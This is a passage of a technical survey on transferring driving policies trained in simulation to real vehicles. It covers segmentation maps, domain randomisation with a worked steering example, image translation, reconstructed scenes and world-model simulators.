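Segmentation moves the need for real data from the policy to the segmentation network, and labels for that network are expensive. Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020), in *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, cite an average of 90 minutes to label one Cityscapes image. They tested how many labels a driving policy needs, using CARLA for the images and the driving:

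| Labels for the segmentation network | Estimated labelling time | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 images, 14 classes, precise outlines | 7,500 hours | 50% |
| 1,600 images, 6 classes, boxes around objects | 50 hours | 58% |

The six classes are road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, red light and green light. In a separate test with perfect labels, reducing the classes from 14 to 6 slightly improved the success rate, but using only 5 caused many failures. Labelling cost is therefore a weak objection for ordinary streets, where public datasets also exist. It matters more for unusual terrain, where Sim2Seg offers a way to avoid it.

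A more serious problem is that segmentation errors differ between simulated and real images. The network that Müller's team trained only in CARLA is one example. Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021) report another in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*. They trained a network in CARLA to mark vehicles on a top-down map and tested it on real driving data. The overlap with the true map was about 10%, and it rose to 18% when they placed the simulated vehicles more realistically and adapted the network with unlabelled real images.

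Training a driving policy in simulation on a segmentation network's imperfect output helps only if the network makes the same kinds of errors there as on the road. A network trained on real images may work nearly as well in simulation, but similar scores don't show that the errors are alike. With a score of 92 on simulated images and 87 on real ones, the mistakes might be ragged kerbs in CARLA and puddles that look like holes on the road. On its last lap, MILER's policy met an error it had not practised with, because its simulated maps had no rain.

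Hills affect only systems that project a camera image onto the ground as if it were flat. Müller's truck avoided the problem by keeping the camera's viewpoint, but this required training with many camera positions. MILER avoided it by using lidar. For cars with only cameras, a learned correction such as Reiher's is an option if its training scenes include hills.

Classes also omit details that human drivers use. A map with a single vehicle class looks the same whether or not the car ahead has its brake lights on, and it cannot show a police officer waving traffic through. Developers can add classes, as Behl's team did for red and green lights, but each one needs labels, and the segmentation model has to recognize it reliably. The Wisconsin map has a traffic-light channel, but the policy still ran red lights. Behl's finding that six classes are enough comes from a benchmark in which the policy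 only has to reach its destination in time and without a collision, so it is little evidence about whether policies need to recognize gestures.

### The route has to come from somewhere else

A perfect class map shows every road at a junction but not which one to take. *InDRiVE* (2025) makes the distinction clear because its policy, trained in CARLA, receives a front-view segmentation image and nothing else. The simulator still uses route waypoints to calculate the reward, but the policy has no way of knowing which turn the route takes. The other systems add a route input:

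| System | Class map | Route input |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Two classes, camera view | Left, straight or right, from a person |
| So and colleagues | Six classes, camera view | A goal position |
| Huang and colleagues | 14 channels, top-down | 15 waypoints from a recorded drive |
| Steinecker and colleagues | Four classes, top-down | 80 waypoints as a rough guide |

Class maps can make the route easier to supply, because a policy that recognises the road does not need a precise path. MILER's vehicles were about a metre from their waypoints on average, partly because they steered around obstacles. The only route information Müller's truck received was a single word at each junction.

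A waypoint that is 3 metres off on a gravel track may still lead somewhere drivable, but on a two-lane street it can lead into oncoming traffic. MILER's four classes include no lane markings, so its map would show both lanes as equally drivable.

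## Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator at random during training so that the real world ideally falls within the range of variation the policy has trained on. Unlike segmentation, which removes many of the differences between simulated and real images before they reach the policy, it leaves those differences in place. Sim2Seg, for example, uses landscapes with random textures and light. Developers can also vary how the simulated vehicle moves. The basic method needs no data from the real car.

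### The training objective

*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the method as an optimisation problem:

θ* = argmax_θ E_{m∼p} [ J_m(π_θ) ]

θ stands for the weights of the policy π_θ, and m is one complete setting of the simulator, for example a friction value, a steering delay and the position of the sun. The training program draws m from the distribution p, usually at the start of each episode. J_m is the policy's expected return (its expected discounted sum of rewards) in simulator m. Training without domain randomisation is the special case in which p always gives the same m.

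The developers choose the distribution p over simulators, and the formula has no term for the real car. The optimal policy is therefore the one with the best average performance over p, even if another policy would do better in the simulator that most resembles the real car.

Visual randomisation varies textures, colours, lighting and camera position. Dynamics randomisation varies the vehicle's mass, tyre friction, steering response and delays. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Alrifaee and colleagues, 2026) divides dynamics randomisation into physical properties, such as mass and friction, and control properties, such as delay.

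Randomising the colour of a wall doesn't affect the correct steering angle, so the policy can learn to ignore the colour. If the steering response is randomised, however, the correct command varies with it, and a policy that cannot infer the current response has to compromise between the commands that suit different responses.

### Early results in robotics

The first well-known results came from robot arms and drones. As *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector in 2017 using only synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. The same year, Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained in randomised virtual buildings.

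Peng and colleagues applied the idea to dynamics in 2017. They varied the masses and damping of a simulated robot arm's links, among other things, and the resulting policy pushed objects on a real table.

### A steering example

A simple controller shows what dynamics randomisation does. At each step, it tries to correct a fraction k of the car's lateral offset, and the car responds with a gain g. A gain of 1 means that the car moves exactly as far as the controller intended, and a gain of 2 means that it moves twice as far. Each step therefore multiplies the offset by

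1 − kg

The offset shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1. A negative factor means that the car overshoots to the other side.

If the simulated car has g = 1, the best choice is k = 1, which removes the whole offset in one step. On a real car with g = 2.2, the same k multiplies the offset by −1.2 at each step. An offset of 0.5 metres becomes 0.6 metres on the other side, then 0.72, then 0.86, and the car leaves its lane.

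Now suppose the developers draw g at random between 0.5 and 2.5, with every value equally likely, and choose the k that minimises the average squared offset after one step. That average is proportional to

E[(1 − kg)²] = 1 − 2k E[g] + k² E[g²]

which is smallest at k = E[g] / E[g²]. The mean of g is 1.5 and the mean of g² is 2.58, so k is about 0.58. For a wider range, from 0.5 to 6, the same calculation gives about 0.25.

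| Controller | Factor at g = 0.5 | At g = 1 | At g = 2.2 | At g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for g = 1 (k = 1) | 0.50 | 0 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| Randomised, 0.5 to 2.5 (k = 0.58) | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.28 | −1.32 |
| Randomised, 0.5 to 6 (k = 0.25) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The controller with k = 0.58 works on the car with g = 2.2, but it is slower in the original simulator, where it needs three steps to get the offset below a tenth of its starting value. A controller with k = 0.25 needs nine. Robustness reduces performance in the original simulator, and a wider randomisation range reduces it further.

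The training range also has to include the real car's steering gain. With k = 0.58, the offset grows again once g exceeds about 3.4. The controller tolerates gains somewhat above 2.5, the top of its training range, only because the example is so simple. A gain that is too low does less harm. The Wisconsin van turns only about 0.43 times as sharply as the simulated car for the same steering command, and at that gain the controller still corrects the offset, but slowly.

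An average can also hide failures. With k = 1, the average squared offset over the range 0.5 to 2.5 falls to 58% of its starting value after one step, even though the offset is growing for a quarter of the cars. After ten steps the average is about 119 times its starting value, so episodes have to be long enough for instability to show up in the return.

### Ten policies on a full-size car

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) tested randomisation with a passenger car in public-road scenarios in *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving*. The project was a collaboration between the Polish company deepsense.ai, Volkswagen and the University of Warsaw.

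The policy received a front-camera image of 134 by 84 pixels, a segmentation map of the same view, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. The map labelled each pixel as road, road marking or everything else. The team trained the segmentation network on a mixture of CARLA images and labelled real images, some from surroundings like those of the test drives. The driving policy learned only in simulation.

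Training used reinforcement learning in CARLA, with a reward for following a reference path. An episode failed if the car hit something or strayed more than 5 metres from the path. Each training run took about 100 million frames, or 115 days of driving at ten decisions a second. The policy controlled only the steering angle, while a conventional controller held the speed constant.

The standard randomisation was visual. It included ten weather presets, two levels of rendering quality, and noise, blur, brightness changes and blanked-out patches in the camera image. The team also matched the simulated car's maximum steering angle and steering delay to values measured on the real car.

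The real tests covered nine scenarios totalling about 2.5 kilometres, at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour. Four of them had also been part of training, in virtual copies of the test area. Over more than 400 drives, the team measured the share of the distance the car drove without intervention. Some interventions were inevitable because the training simulator did not include the other traffic found on real roads.

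| Policy | Difference from the base policy | Result on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Very good |
| Less randomisation | One weather preset, low rendering quality, unaltered camera images | Worst of the ten |
| Dynamics randomisation | Random target speed, steering response, delay and sensor noise | Weak |
| Dynamics randomisation with memory | The same, in a network that can remember earlier observations | Weak, slightly worse than without memory |
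| Discrete steering | Chooses among 23 fixed angles | Poor, with severe weaving |
| Discrete steering, regularised | Further training with a penalty on large network weights and less random steering | Much better, almost no weaving |
| Base, regularised | Trained with regularisation | Slightly better than the base |
| Segmentation only | No camera image, only the class map | Slightly worse than the base |
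| Waypoint output | Chooses among 13 directions, and a controller steers to the point | Better in some scenarios with several possible paths |
| Depth prediction | Also learns to estimate distances | No improvement |

The policy trained with less randomisation learned faster in simulation, but it did worse than the standard version in a simulated town and weather that neither had trained on, and it came last on the real car. This is direct evidence for visual randomisation, although the team removed all three kinds of variation at once, so the comparison does not show which one mattered.

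The result for dynamics randomisation is more surprising. Osiński and colleagues suggest that their ranges may have matched the real car poorly, or that the network with memory overfitted. Another possible explanation comes from the steering example, where randomising g when it is known only makes the controller slower. The team had already set the steering angle and delay to measured values, which may have closed much of the dynamics gap.

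In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Methods for Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Osiński (2023) calls domain randomisation the key enabler of the sim-to-real transfer. The comparison supports this for visual randomisation but not for dynamics randomisation. The evidence is also noisy, because the team tested ten policies on nine scenarios with about four or five drives for each combination, and trained only one to four networks for each variant. Among the policies that drove decently, simulation scores predicted real-world performance poorly.

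The team examined 25 drives with unusually bad results. According to *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for autonomous driving*, the project's website, the operator had given the wrong command in three of them. A recurring error in the others was trying to drive on the pavement, mostly in the same three scenarios. Even the better policies were less reliable at junctions with several exits, where they usually chose the right direction but often turned by the wrong amount.

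### When randomisation provably transfers

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which a policy trained with domain randomisation must also do well in the real world. They model the simulator as a set of M possible worlds and assume that the real one is among them, although nobody knows which. The gap is the difference in real-world return between the best policy and the one trained with randomisation. With rewards scaled to at most 1 per step, the gap over H steps is at most H.

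Suppose some policy loses at most C, compared with the best possible, in each of the M worlds. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M worlds add up to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any one world, including the real one, is at most MC.

A policy can use memory to achieve a small C. It tries informative actions, infers from the results which world it is in, and acts accordingly. In the steering example, a controller with k = 0.58 that measures an offset going from 0.5 metres to −0.14 can calculate that g is 2.2. It then sets k to 1/2.2 and removes the remaining offset in the next step, whereas a controller without memory has to keep using 0.58.

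Chen and colleagues prove that the randomised policy's sim-to-real gap grows roughly with the square root of H, the number of steps in the drive. A drive 100 times as long has about ten times the total loss, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of H. If the policy has no memory, the gap can grow in proportion to H.

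The paper's conditions, which it calls mild, fit driving badly. One is that the system can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. A robot arm can usually do this, but a car cannot after a crash. The paper proves that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H. A policy that experiments to identify the car it is driving also has to do so in traffic.

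For a continuous range of parameters, the theorem requires the real world to have close neighbours in which the policy performs similarly, and the main term of the guarantee is divided by the probability of drawing one of them. Doubling the range of each of five parameters makes that probability 32 times smaller and weakens the main term by the same factor. This is the theoretical version of the loss from wide ranges in the table above.

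Later work has not removed these limits. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) still assumes that some simulator setting reproduces the real world exactly. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which trains a controller to balance a pole on a cart, notes that all known bounds of this kind require a finite set of actions, while most robots, like cars, have continuous controls.

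### Choosing the ranges

Most teams choose the randomisation ranges by hand, and can make them too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with the intermediate set. The errors in sideways and turning speed hardly changed.

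*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found the same trade-off in a racing task. More variation in tyre friction made lap times longer but reduced the error from leaving the track. Varying all the vehicle model parameters was worse on both measures than varying friction alone. The paper concludes that randomisation cannot fully compensate for an inaccurate model of the car.

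Automatic domain randomisation widens the randomisation ranges as the policy improves, instead of keeping them fixed. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand that manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube. For a driving policy, this curriculum keeps an untrained policy out of the hardest conditions, where it would learn nothing, but it does not show whether the final ranges include the real car's parameters.

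Real data can help choose the randomisation distribution. SimOpt, from 2019, adjusts the distribution until simulated motions match recorded real ones. BayRn, from 2021, trains a policy, measures its return on the real robot and uses the result to choose the next distribution. On a car, BayRn is often difficult to use because the reward requires measuring lateral offset. SimOpt needs only recordings of how the vehicle moved, not a real-world reward.

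*Race to Recovery* (2026) combines measurement with randomisation for a car that has to drift:

1. The team measures what it can, such as mass, wheelbase and maximum steering angle.
2. It records the car under manual control, replays the same commands in simulation and picks the remaining parameters that make the two motions agree best. These include how slowly the steering and speed respond.
3. It randomises only the parameters that remain uncertain or matter most, including the steering delay, the limits on steering rate and acceleration, and four tyre parameters.

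Each randomised parameter becomes θ₀(1 + ε), where θ₀ is the fitted value and ε comes from a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 5%, for example, no parameter would move more than 15% from its fitted value. Some variation is still needed because tyres wear and the battery's charge level changes how the car responds. In the steering example, the team first measures g and then varies it a little, which slows the car much less than covering every value from 0.5 to 2.5.

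### Driving results from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from vehicles driven near their physical limits. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained several policies to drift along a figure of eight, each without one kind of randomisation. Each policy then drove 100 simulated trials under a wider range of conditions than usual.

| Training | Success rate in simulation | Average distance from the path |
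|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 75% | 0.146 m |
| Without random tyres | 73% | 0.158 m |
| Without random starting states | 46% | 0.233 m |
| Without random disturbances | 80% | 0.159 m |
| Without random paths | 73% | 0.222 m |

Only the policy with full randomisation transferred to the real vehicle. The version without disturbances had the highest success rate in simulation, though a difference of five successes in 100 could easily be due to chance. Random starting states had the largest effect. They leave the images and physics unchanged but put the vehicle in situations it would otherwise rarely reach, much like the shifted camera views NVIDIA used for imitation learning.

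In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation or noise survived 95% of simulated runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two randomised policies. On the physical robot, it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. The simulated results did not reveal this problem because the policy's assumptions held exactly only in the simulator.

For ordinary traffic, randomisation is now usually combined with self-play, in which copies of one policy control many vehicles at once. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a vehicle model adapted from GIGAFLOW, a self-play system described in a later section. In each episode, every vehicle gets a random length between 3.5 and 5.5 metres, a random width, and four coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 that change its throttle, steering and other responses.

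The policy receives these coefficients as inputs, so it doesn't have to compromise between cars or use memory to infer which one it is driving. In the steering example, the controller would receive g and use k = 1/g. On a physical car, somebody would have to measure the coefficients, and a wrong value would make the policy control the car as if it were a different one.

*TerraZero* (2026) attributes its policy's robustness to randomisation rather than to memorised patterns in the data. To test this, the team trained a separate policy on each of several driving datasets and scored it on the others. The paper calls this zero-shot transfer, but the transfer is between datasets inside a simulator, with no physical car involved. The test measures how well the policies handle unfamiliar roads and traffic. Showing that randomisation is the reason would also require training policies without it.

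Wang reports the most realistic deployment, in which DriveRL, the simulation-trained policy in DriveZero, drove a small fleet of cars in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. Training used self-play, extensive randomisation and recorded outputs of the car's own perception software, so the policy practised with that software's real errors. It used human driving only to set up scenes and goals. The paper gives no intervention rate for this demonstration and doesn't separate the effect of randomisation from that of the recorded perception errors.

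### Mismatches in meaning

Domain randomisation helps a policy handle differences in degree, such as a darker street or a slower steering motor, but not cases where an input or a command means something different on the real car.

If a positive steering command turns the simulated car right and the real one left, g in the steering example is −1, and a controller with k = 1 doubles the offset at every step. If the developers extend the range of g to run from −1 to 1, its mean is zero, so the best k is also zero and the randomised controller never steers. A controller with memory could discover the sign from its first move, but that move would be in the wrong direction half the time.

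Mismatched units cause a similar problem. If the policy outputs degrees but the car uses radians, g is about 57. Randomising g from 0.5 to 57 gives k = 0.026, and a car with g = 1 would then need 87 steps to reduce its offset to a tenth of its initial value. Fixing the conversion takes one line of code. There are separate methods for the more general problem of converting commands between vehicles.

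Real roads can also have features that the simulated ones lack, and randomising appearance does not add them. CARLA's first two towns have only double-line road markings, and a policy that Osiński and colleagues trained there did not react to single lines in footage of real roads. Their random weather and camera noise had changed how the double lines looked but never produced single lines. New maps with single lines solved the problem.

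An error in the reward can also persist across every randomised simulator. On one bend, the team's car drove over the kerb, first in simulation and then on the real road. According to the paper, the reference points were too far apart, so the straight line between two of them crossed the kerb. According to the project's website, the reference points floated above the road and the penalty included the height difference, which the policy could reduce by driving with its right wheels on the kerb. In both accounts the policy transferred successfully, and the mistake came from the reward.

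Randomising k and g also does not correct a constant error of b metres in the measured lateral offset, because they affect only how quickly the car settles b metres to one side of its path. When the offset is the policy's only input, training with random values of b does not help either, because the policy cannot detect the error from the offset alone. If the policy also has a camera, it can learn to rely more on the visible lane than on the measured offset, provided it can recognise the lane in real images.

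## Making simulated images match real ones

Developers can try to make simulated and real images look alike, whereas domain randomisation leaves simulated images unrealistic and relies on their variety to prepare the policy for real ones. In image translation, a neural network makes simulated images look real or real images look simulated. In scene reconstruction, a program builds the simulator from recordings of real streets, so its images already look close to real. Translation needs real images but no record of how the car moved or steered. Reconstruction also needs the camera's position for each image.

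### Translation without matched pairs

An image translator is easiest to train on pairs of images that show the same place from the same position, one rendered and one real. Collecting such pairs requires an exact virtual copy of the test site. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature car whose track is small enough to copy. The team trained a translator on 2,559 matched pairs to make the simulator's images more realistic. A policy trained on real images drove in the simulator with an average route error of 13.1 centimetres with translation and 28.0 without it.

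For ordinary roads, developers usually have only simulated and real images that don't show matching scenes. They can still train a translator with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator converts simulated images into realistic ones, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real images. This makes the output look real but doesn't ensure that it shows the same road as the input. Many systems therefore translate each image to the other domain and back, and penalise any difference from the original.

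### Steering learned from simulator labels alone

Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, combined image translation with imitation learning. They generated winding country roads at random and had a simple program drive along them, steering in proportion to its true distance from the lane centre. They also added noise to its steering, as Müller and colleagues did.

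The simulated dataset had about 60,000 images with steering labels. The real dataset had about 58,000 camera images from the test road, with no steering labels, positions or waypoints.

The system has one encoder for simulated images and another for real ones. Both convert an image into a compact set of numbers, called a latent code, and they are trained to produce the same code for the same scene. A decoder for each domain turns codes back into images. A controller network predicts the steering angle from the code and is trained only on the simulator's labels. On the real car, the system needs only the encoder for real images and the controller, so it does not have to generate images while driving.

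Seven loss terms shape the code. The table shows how much the steering error on recorded real images grew when the team removed each one, averaged over three training runs.

| Loss | What it penalises | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Differences between an image and its decoded version | 1.26 times |
| Cyclic reconstruction | Differences between an image and the result of translating it to the other domain and back | 2.40 times |
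| Latent reconstruction | Differences between an image's code and the code of its translation | 1.27 times |
| Adversarial | Translations that a discriminator can tell from images of the target domain | 1.51 times |
| Perceptual | Differences in content between an image and its translation, measured with an image-recognition network | 1.44 times |
| Control | Differences between predicted steering and the simulated driver's | 1.43 times |
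| Cyclic control | Differences between the steering predicted from an image and from its translation | 1.07 times |

The network learned nothing useful without the control loss, so for that row the team kept the loss but stopped it from influencing the encoders. The increase suggests that a code shaped by both tasks is better for steering than one shaped by translation alone.

Bewley's team then compared the full system with five simpler ones on a real car. The car drove at 10 kilometres per hour on a private, 250-metre one-lane road with no other traffic.

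| Policy | Steering error on recorded real images | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Always drives straight | 0.093 | 23 m |
| Trained in simulation, no adaptation | 0.272 | 9 m |
| Real images translated into simulated ones while driving | 0.234 | 10 m |
| Trained on simulated images translated into realistic ones | 0.045 | 28 m |
| Codes aligned by a discriminator, no translation | 0.071 | 15 m |
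| Full system | 0.087 | No intervention in 3 km |

The errors are averaged over eight ranges of steering angle so that straight driving does not dominate. They are a poor predictor of how well a policy drives. The policy with the lowest error needed an intervention every 28 metres, while the full system had almost the same error as always driving straight. The loss comparison above uses the same kind of measurement, so it is only weak evidence about which loss terms matter on the road.

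The difference on the road itself is too large to be chance. However, the 3 kilometres were only 12 laps of one short road, where the real training images were also collected, and even there the true rate could be as high as one intervention per kilometre. The team also demonstrated lane following on quiet public streets in Cambridge, in sun, cloud and rain, but reported no intervention rate for them.

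The method needed only images from the real world, which matters when labels are missing. Anyone with a camera can collect the images, whereas measuring the distance from the lane centre requires the positioning and mapping equipment described earlier. Someone still has to drive the road first.

### Translation can change the road

In Cambridge, the system could drive only where the image translation was correct. When the translation showed a parked car as footpath, the safety driver had to intervene.

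*On the Role of Receptive Field in Unsupervised Sim-to-Real Image Translation* (2020) shows a more extreme case with UNIT, the translation method on which Bewley's system builds. The real training images all came from dashcams on highways, while the simulated ones showed other scenes. UNIT replaced the simulated scene with a highway. This lowers the adversarial loss, because a discriminator trained on real images of only highways will classify anything else as fake. The remedy was to limit the discriminator to small patches of the image, so that its output depended more on texture than on layout.

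The same effect can be hard to notice when the change is small. In Bewley's rural tests, a simulated view from the edge of the road became a realistic view from nearer the middle, because the real recordings contained no views from the edge. The steering label still called for a sharp correction. Bewley and colleagues think this made the car recover more strongly, but a shifted lane could just as easily make the label wrong in a harmful direction.

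Pahk and colleagues measured how image translation affects lane keeping, using it to make CARLA a more realistic test environment for a lane detector trained on real images. With default settings, their translator bent the lane lines and produced nearly identical images for different inputs. They reduced the distortion by trying four values of one training weight and keeping the one that best preserved the edges in the original images.

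The detector found 82.85% of the true lane points in untranslated CARLA images, 84.94% in translated ones and 89.73% in real ones. Translation closed about 30% of the gap. Driving in the simulator improved more. The car completed every lap with translated images but failed two laps without them. It returned to the lane from 4 of 10 starting positions up to 1.5 metres from the lane centre without translation, and from 6 or 7 with it (the paper gives both figures). These are small samples, and none of the tests show whether the simulated results predict real ones.

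A newer method, from Samak, Samak and colleagues' *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025), translates in the opposite direction while the car drives. It uses a diffusion model, adapted with a few simulated examples, to make each real camera frame look like the simulator, so a policy trained only on simulated images receives familiar input. In one test, a track made of black tissue on a green tablecloth stood in for a simulated road with white lines. They report closing more than 40% of the visual gap but rate the method's real-time speed as poor. Any delay widens the dynamics gap.

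### Rebuilding recorded streets

Reconstruction builds a simulated road from a recorded drive, so no one has to draw it by hand. A program fits a three-dimensional model to the drive's camera images, and often to lidar measurements too. It renders the model from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

Neural radiance fields store the scene in a neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. 3D Gaussian splatting stores it as a large number of soft, coloured blobs and renders them much faster. *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents an NVIDIA system that reconstructs a scene of 10 to 20 seconds in about 1.5 seconds. After reconstruction, a program can render the view from a metre to the left of the recorded path.

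The simulator supplies the off-path views that recorded human driving lacks and labels them using geometry. It stores the virtual car's pose and the recorded path in the same coordinates, so it can calculate the lateral offset with the formula given earlier. As in hindsight labelling, a constant positioning error cancels out, but the offset is measured from a human driver's path, which may not follow the lane centre.

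### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such scenes for reinforcement learning. They selected 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving and reconstructed each one. They trained in 3,968 of the scenes and kept the other 337 for testing. The policy first learned to imitate the human drivers, then training alternated between reinforcement learning and more imitation.

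The program calculates separate penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a static one, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far away from the path's direction. Any of these events also ends the episode, because the rendered images become noisy afterwards.

| Further training | Collision ratio | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 m |
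| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 | 0.345 m |
| Four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.089 | 0.257 m |

In the 337 test scenes, these ratios correspond to about 77, 48 and 30 collisions. The mixture avoids most of the extra collisions seen with imitation while staying near the human path. Gao and colleagues also added training terms that push the policy toward the right correction, such as braking when the collision is ahead. With the penalties but without these terms, the ratio was 0.249, no better than imitation.

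All of these tests used scenes made by the same method as the training scenes. A policy that had learned to exploit rendering flaws would have the same advantage in both, so the results do not measure transfer to a physical car.

### comma.ai's two simulators

Evidence from real cars supports a related approach. comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people install in their own cars. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained openpilot's steering in two simulators built from recorded driving (*Learning to Drive from a World Model*).

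One simulator uses reprojection, which takes the estimated distance to every pixel in a recorded image, moves the pixels to where they would appear from another position, and fills in the gaps. This is a more exact version of the method NVIDIA used in 2016, which shifted views by assuming a flat road. It still works only within about 4 metres of the recorded position, and it gets reflections and headlights wrong at night.

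Simulated images also become more distorted the further the virtual car is from the recorded path, so a policy can estimate its offset from the distortion instead of the lane. Real images don't have this distortion. To counter the problem, the team added noise to the image network's output, which limits the output to about 700 bits of information and leaves little room for such details.

The other simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's new pose. comma.ai trained it on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours. The model also receives one second of the recording from a few seconds later. It predicts a path from the virtual car's current position to that recorded future, which becomes the training label. The label comes from a network instead of a formula, but the recorded future, like the reference path,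 is needed to make the label lead back to the lane.

| Test | Trained on recordings only | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The first two tests ran in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with hand-made graphics. The policy trained only on recordings had the smallest open-loop error but by far the worst closed-loop results, which is strong evidence for training on off-path views.

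comma.ai then released both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. Drivers had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with the reprojection policy, over 47,047 trips, and for 52% with the world-model policy, over 40,026. These figures show that people found the policies usable on real roads. They don't give an intervention rate, and the policies controlled only the steering, while conventional software using radar controlled the speed. The paper also has no field results for the policy trained only on recordings, so the size of the gain on real cars is unknown.

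### AlpaSim

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, makes this kind of training available to other groups and comes with more than 900 reconstructed scenes. The policy sends a planned path. A controller and a vehicle model then move the virtual car along it, and a renderer produces the next camera images. Each part is a separate program, so developers can replace one without changing the rest. AlpaSim is also a benchmark, which a later section covers.

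Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, used AlpaSim to retrain openpilot, which originally had no route input and could not turn at junctions. They let the policy drive in reconstructed scenes, collected the off-path positions it reached and calculated a path back from each. The target is the lane centre on a map, shifted by up to half a metre to match where the human drove. The program fits a smooth curve that removes the sideways offset and heading error in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, using the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared.

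Suppose the car is d metres to one side of a straight reference path and parallel to it. If the curve back to the path starts and ends without sideways acceleration, the peak sideways acceleration is about 5.8 × d / T², where T is the time the return takes in seconds. At 3 metres, returning in 2 seconds would require 4.3 metres per second squared, which is too much. Returning in 2.5 seconds requires 2.8, so the program uses that curve as the label. It gives no label when the car is more than 5 metres from the path.

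The average score rose from 0.377 to 0.907 on 433 test scenes, which the team also used to choose its settings. Much of the gain came from ordinary training on human recordings with a route input, which cut the number of scenes scoring zero from 247 to 91. Training on the policy's own off-path positions cut that number to about 35. The last training run took about one hour on one graphics processor, but collecting the data and training the earlier versions brought the total to about 36 hours. The team has not reported tests on a physical car.

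These labels require a map of the scene, which a recording does not contain. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another AlpaSim entry, includes automatic map labelling in its pipeline for this kind of training.

### Far from the recorded path

A reconstruction contains only what the cameras recorded. If the virtual car moves into the next lane, the renderer has to show the far side of a parked van, which no camera recorded, and the result may be blurred, doubled or missing. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that AlpaSim's standard renderer matches real video well near the recorded path but rapidly gets worse farther from it.

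OmniDreams is a world model that can replace that renderer. It starts from one real image and generates video that follows a drawing of the lanes and road users, which AlpaSim updates as the car moves. A text prompt can add snow or change the time of day. The model is much more stable away from the recorded path because it learned what streets look like from about 21,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA also trained a version that repairs flaws in reconstructed images.

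Errors accumulate in generated video because each image depends on earlier ones. On a standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better, OmniDreams scored 95.5 over the first five seconds and 268.4 between seconds 15 and 20. It also takes a lot of computing power, with the four-camera version using 16 high-end graphics processors to run at up to 105 frames per second. Because the model generates video in chunks, the policy in NVIDIA's tests could change its plan only every 0.53 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 5.3 metres.

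NVIDIA tested four policies in both simulators and got the same ranking in each, which it takes as evidence that OmniDreams represents the real world faithfully. This evidence is weak because three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict, and none of the policies drove a physical car in the comparison.

World models can also invent content, as image translators do. In comma.ai's simulator, the generated video has to arrive at the recorded future, and in one example a traffic light turns green to make this possible. When comma.ai commanded a half-metre sideways shift of the virtual car, the generated images showed a smaller one.

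Robotaxi operators are working on similar simulators. According to NVIDIA, Waymo introduced its own world model in 2026, which generates both camera and lidar data and accepts driving commands, scene layouts and written prompts. NVIDIA's description includes no figures for how much training in the simulator improves Waymo's cars.

### Traffic that does not react

In RAD's scenes, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. RAD's training terms encourage the policy to accelerate when it is hit from behind. On a real road, the driver behind would usually brake, so the policy may learn to speed up when it should slow down.

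*Lao Siji* avoids this by training only the steering. None of its labels include slowing down, and a separate rule keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead. This is sensible with replayed traffic, but the policy learns nothing from the simulator about when to brake.

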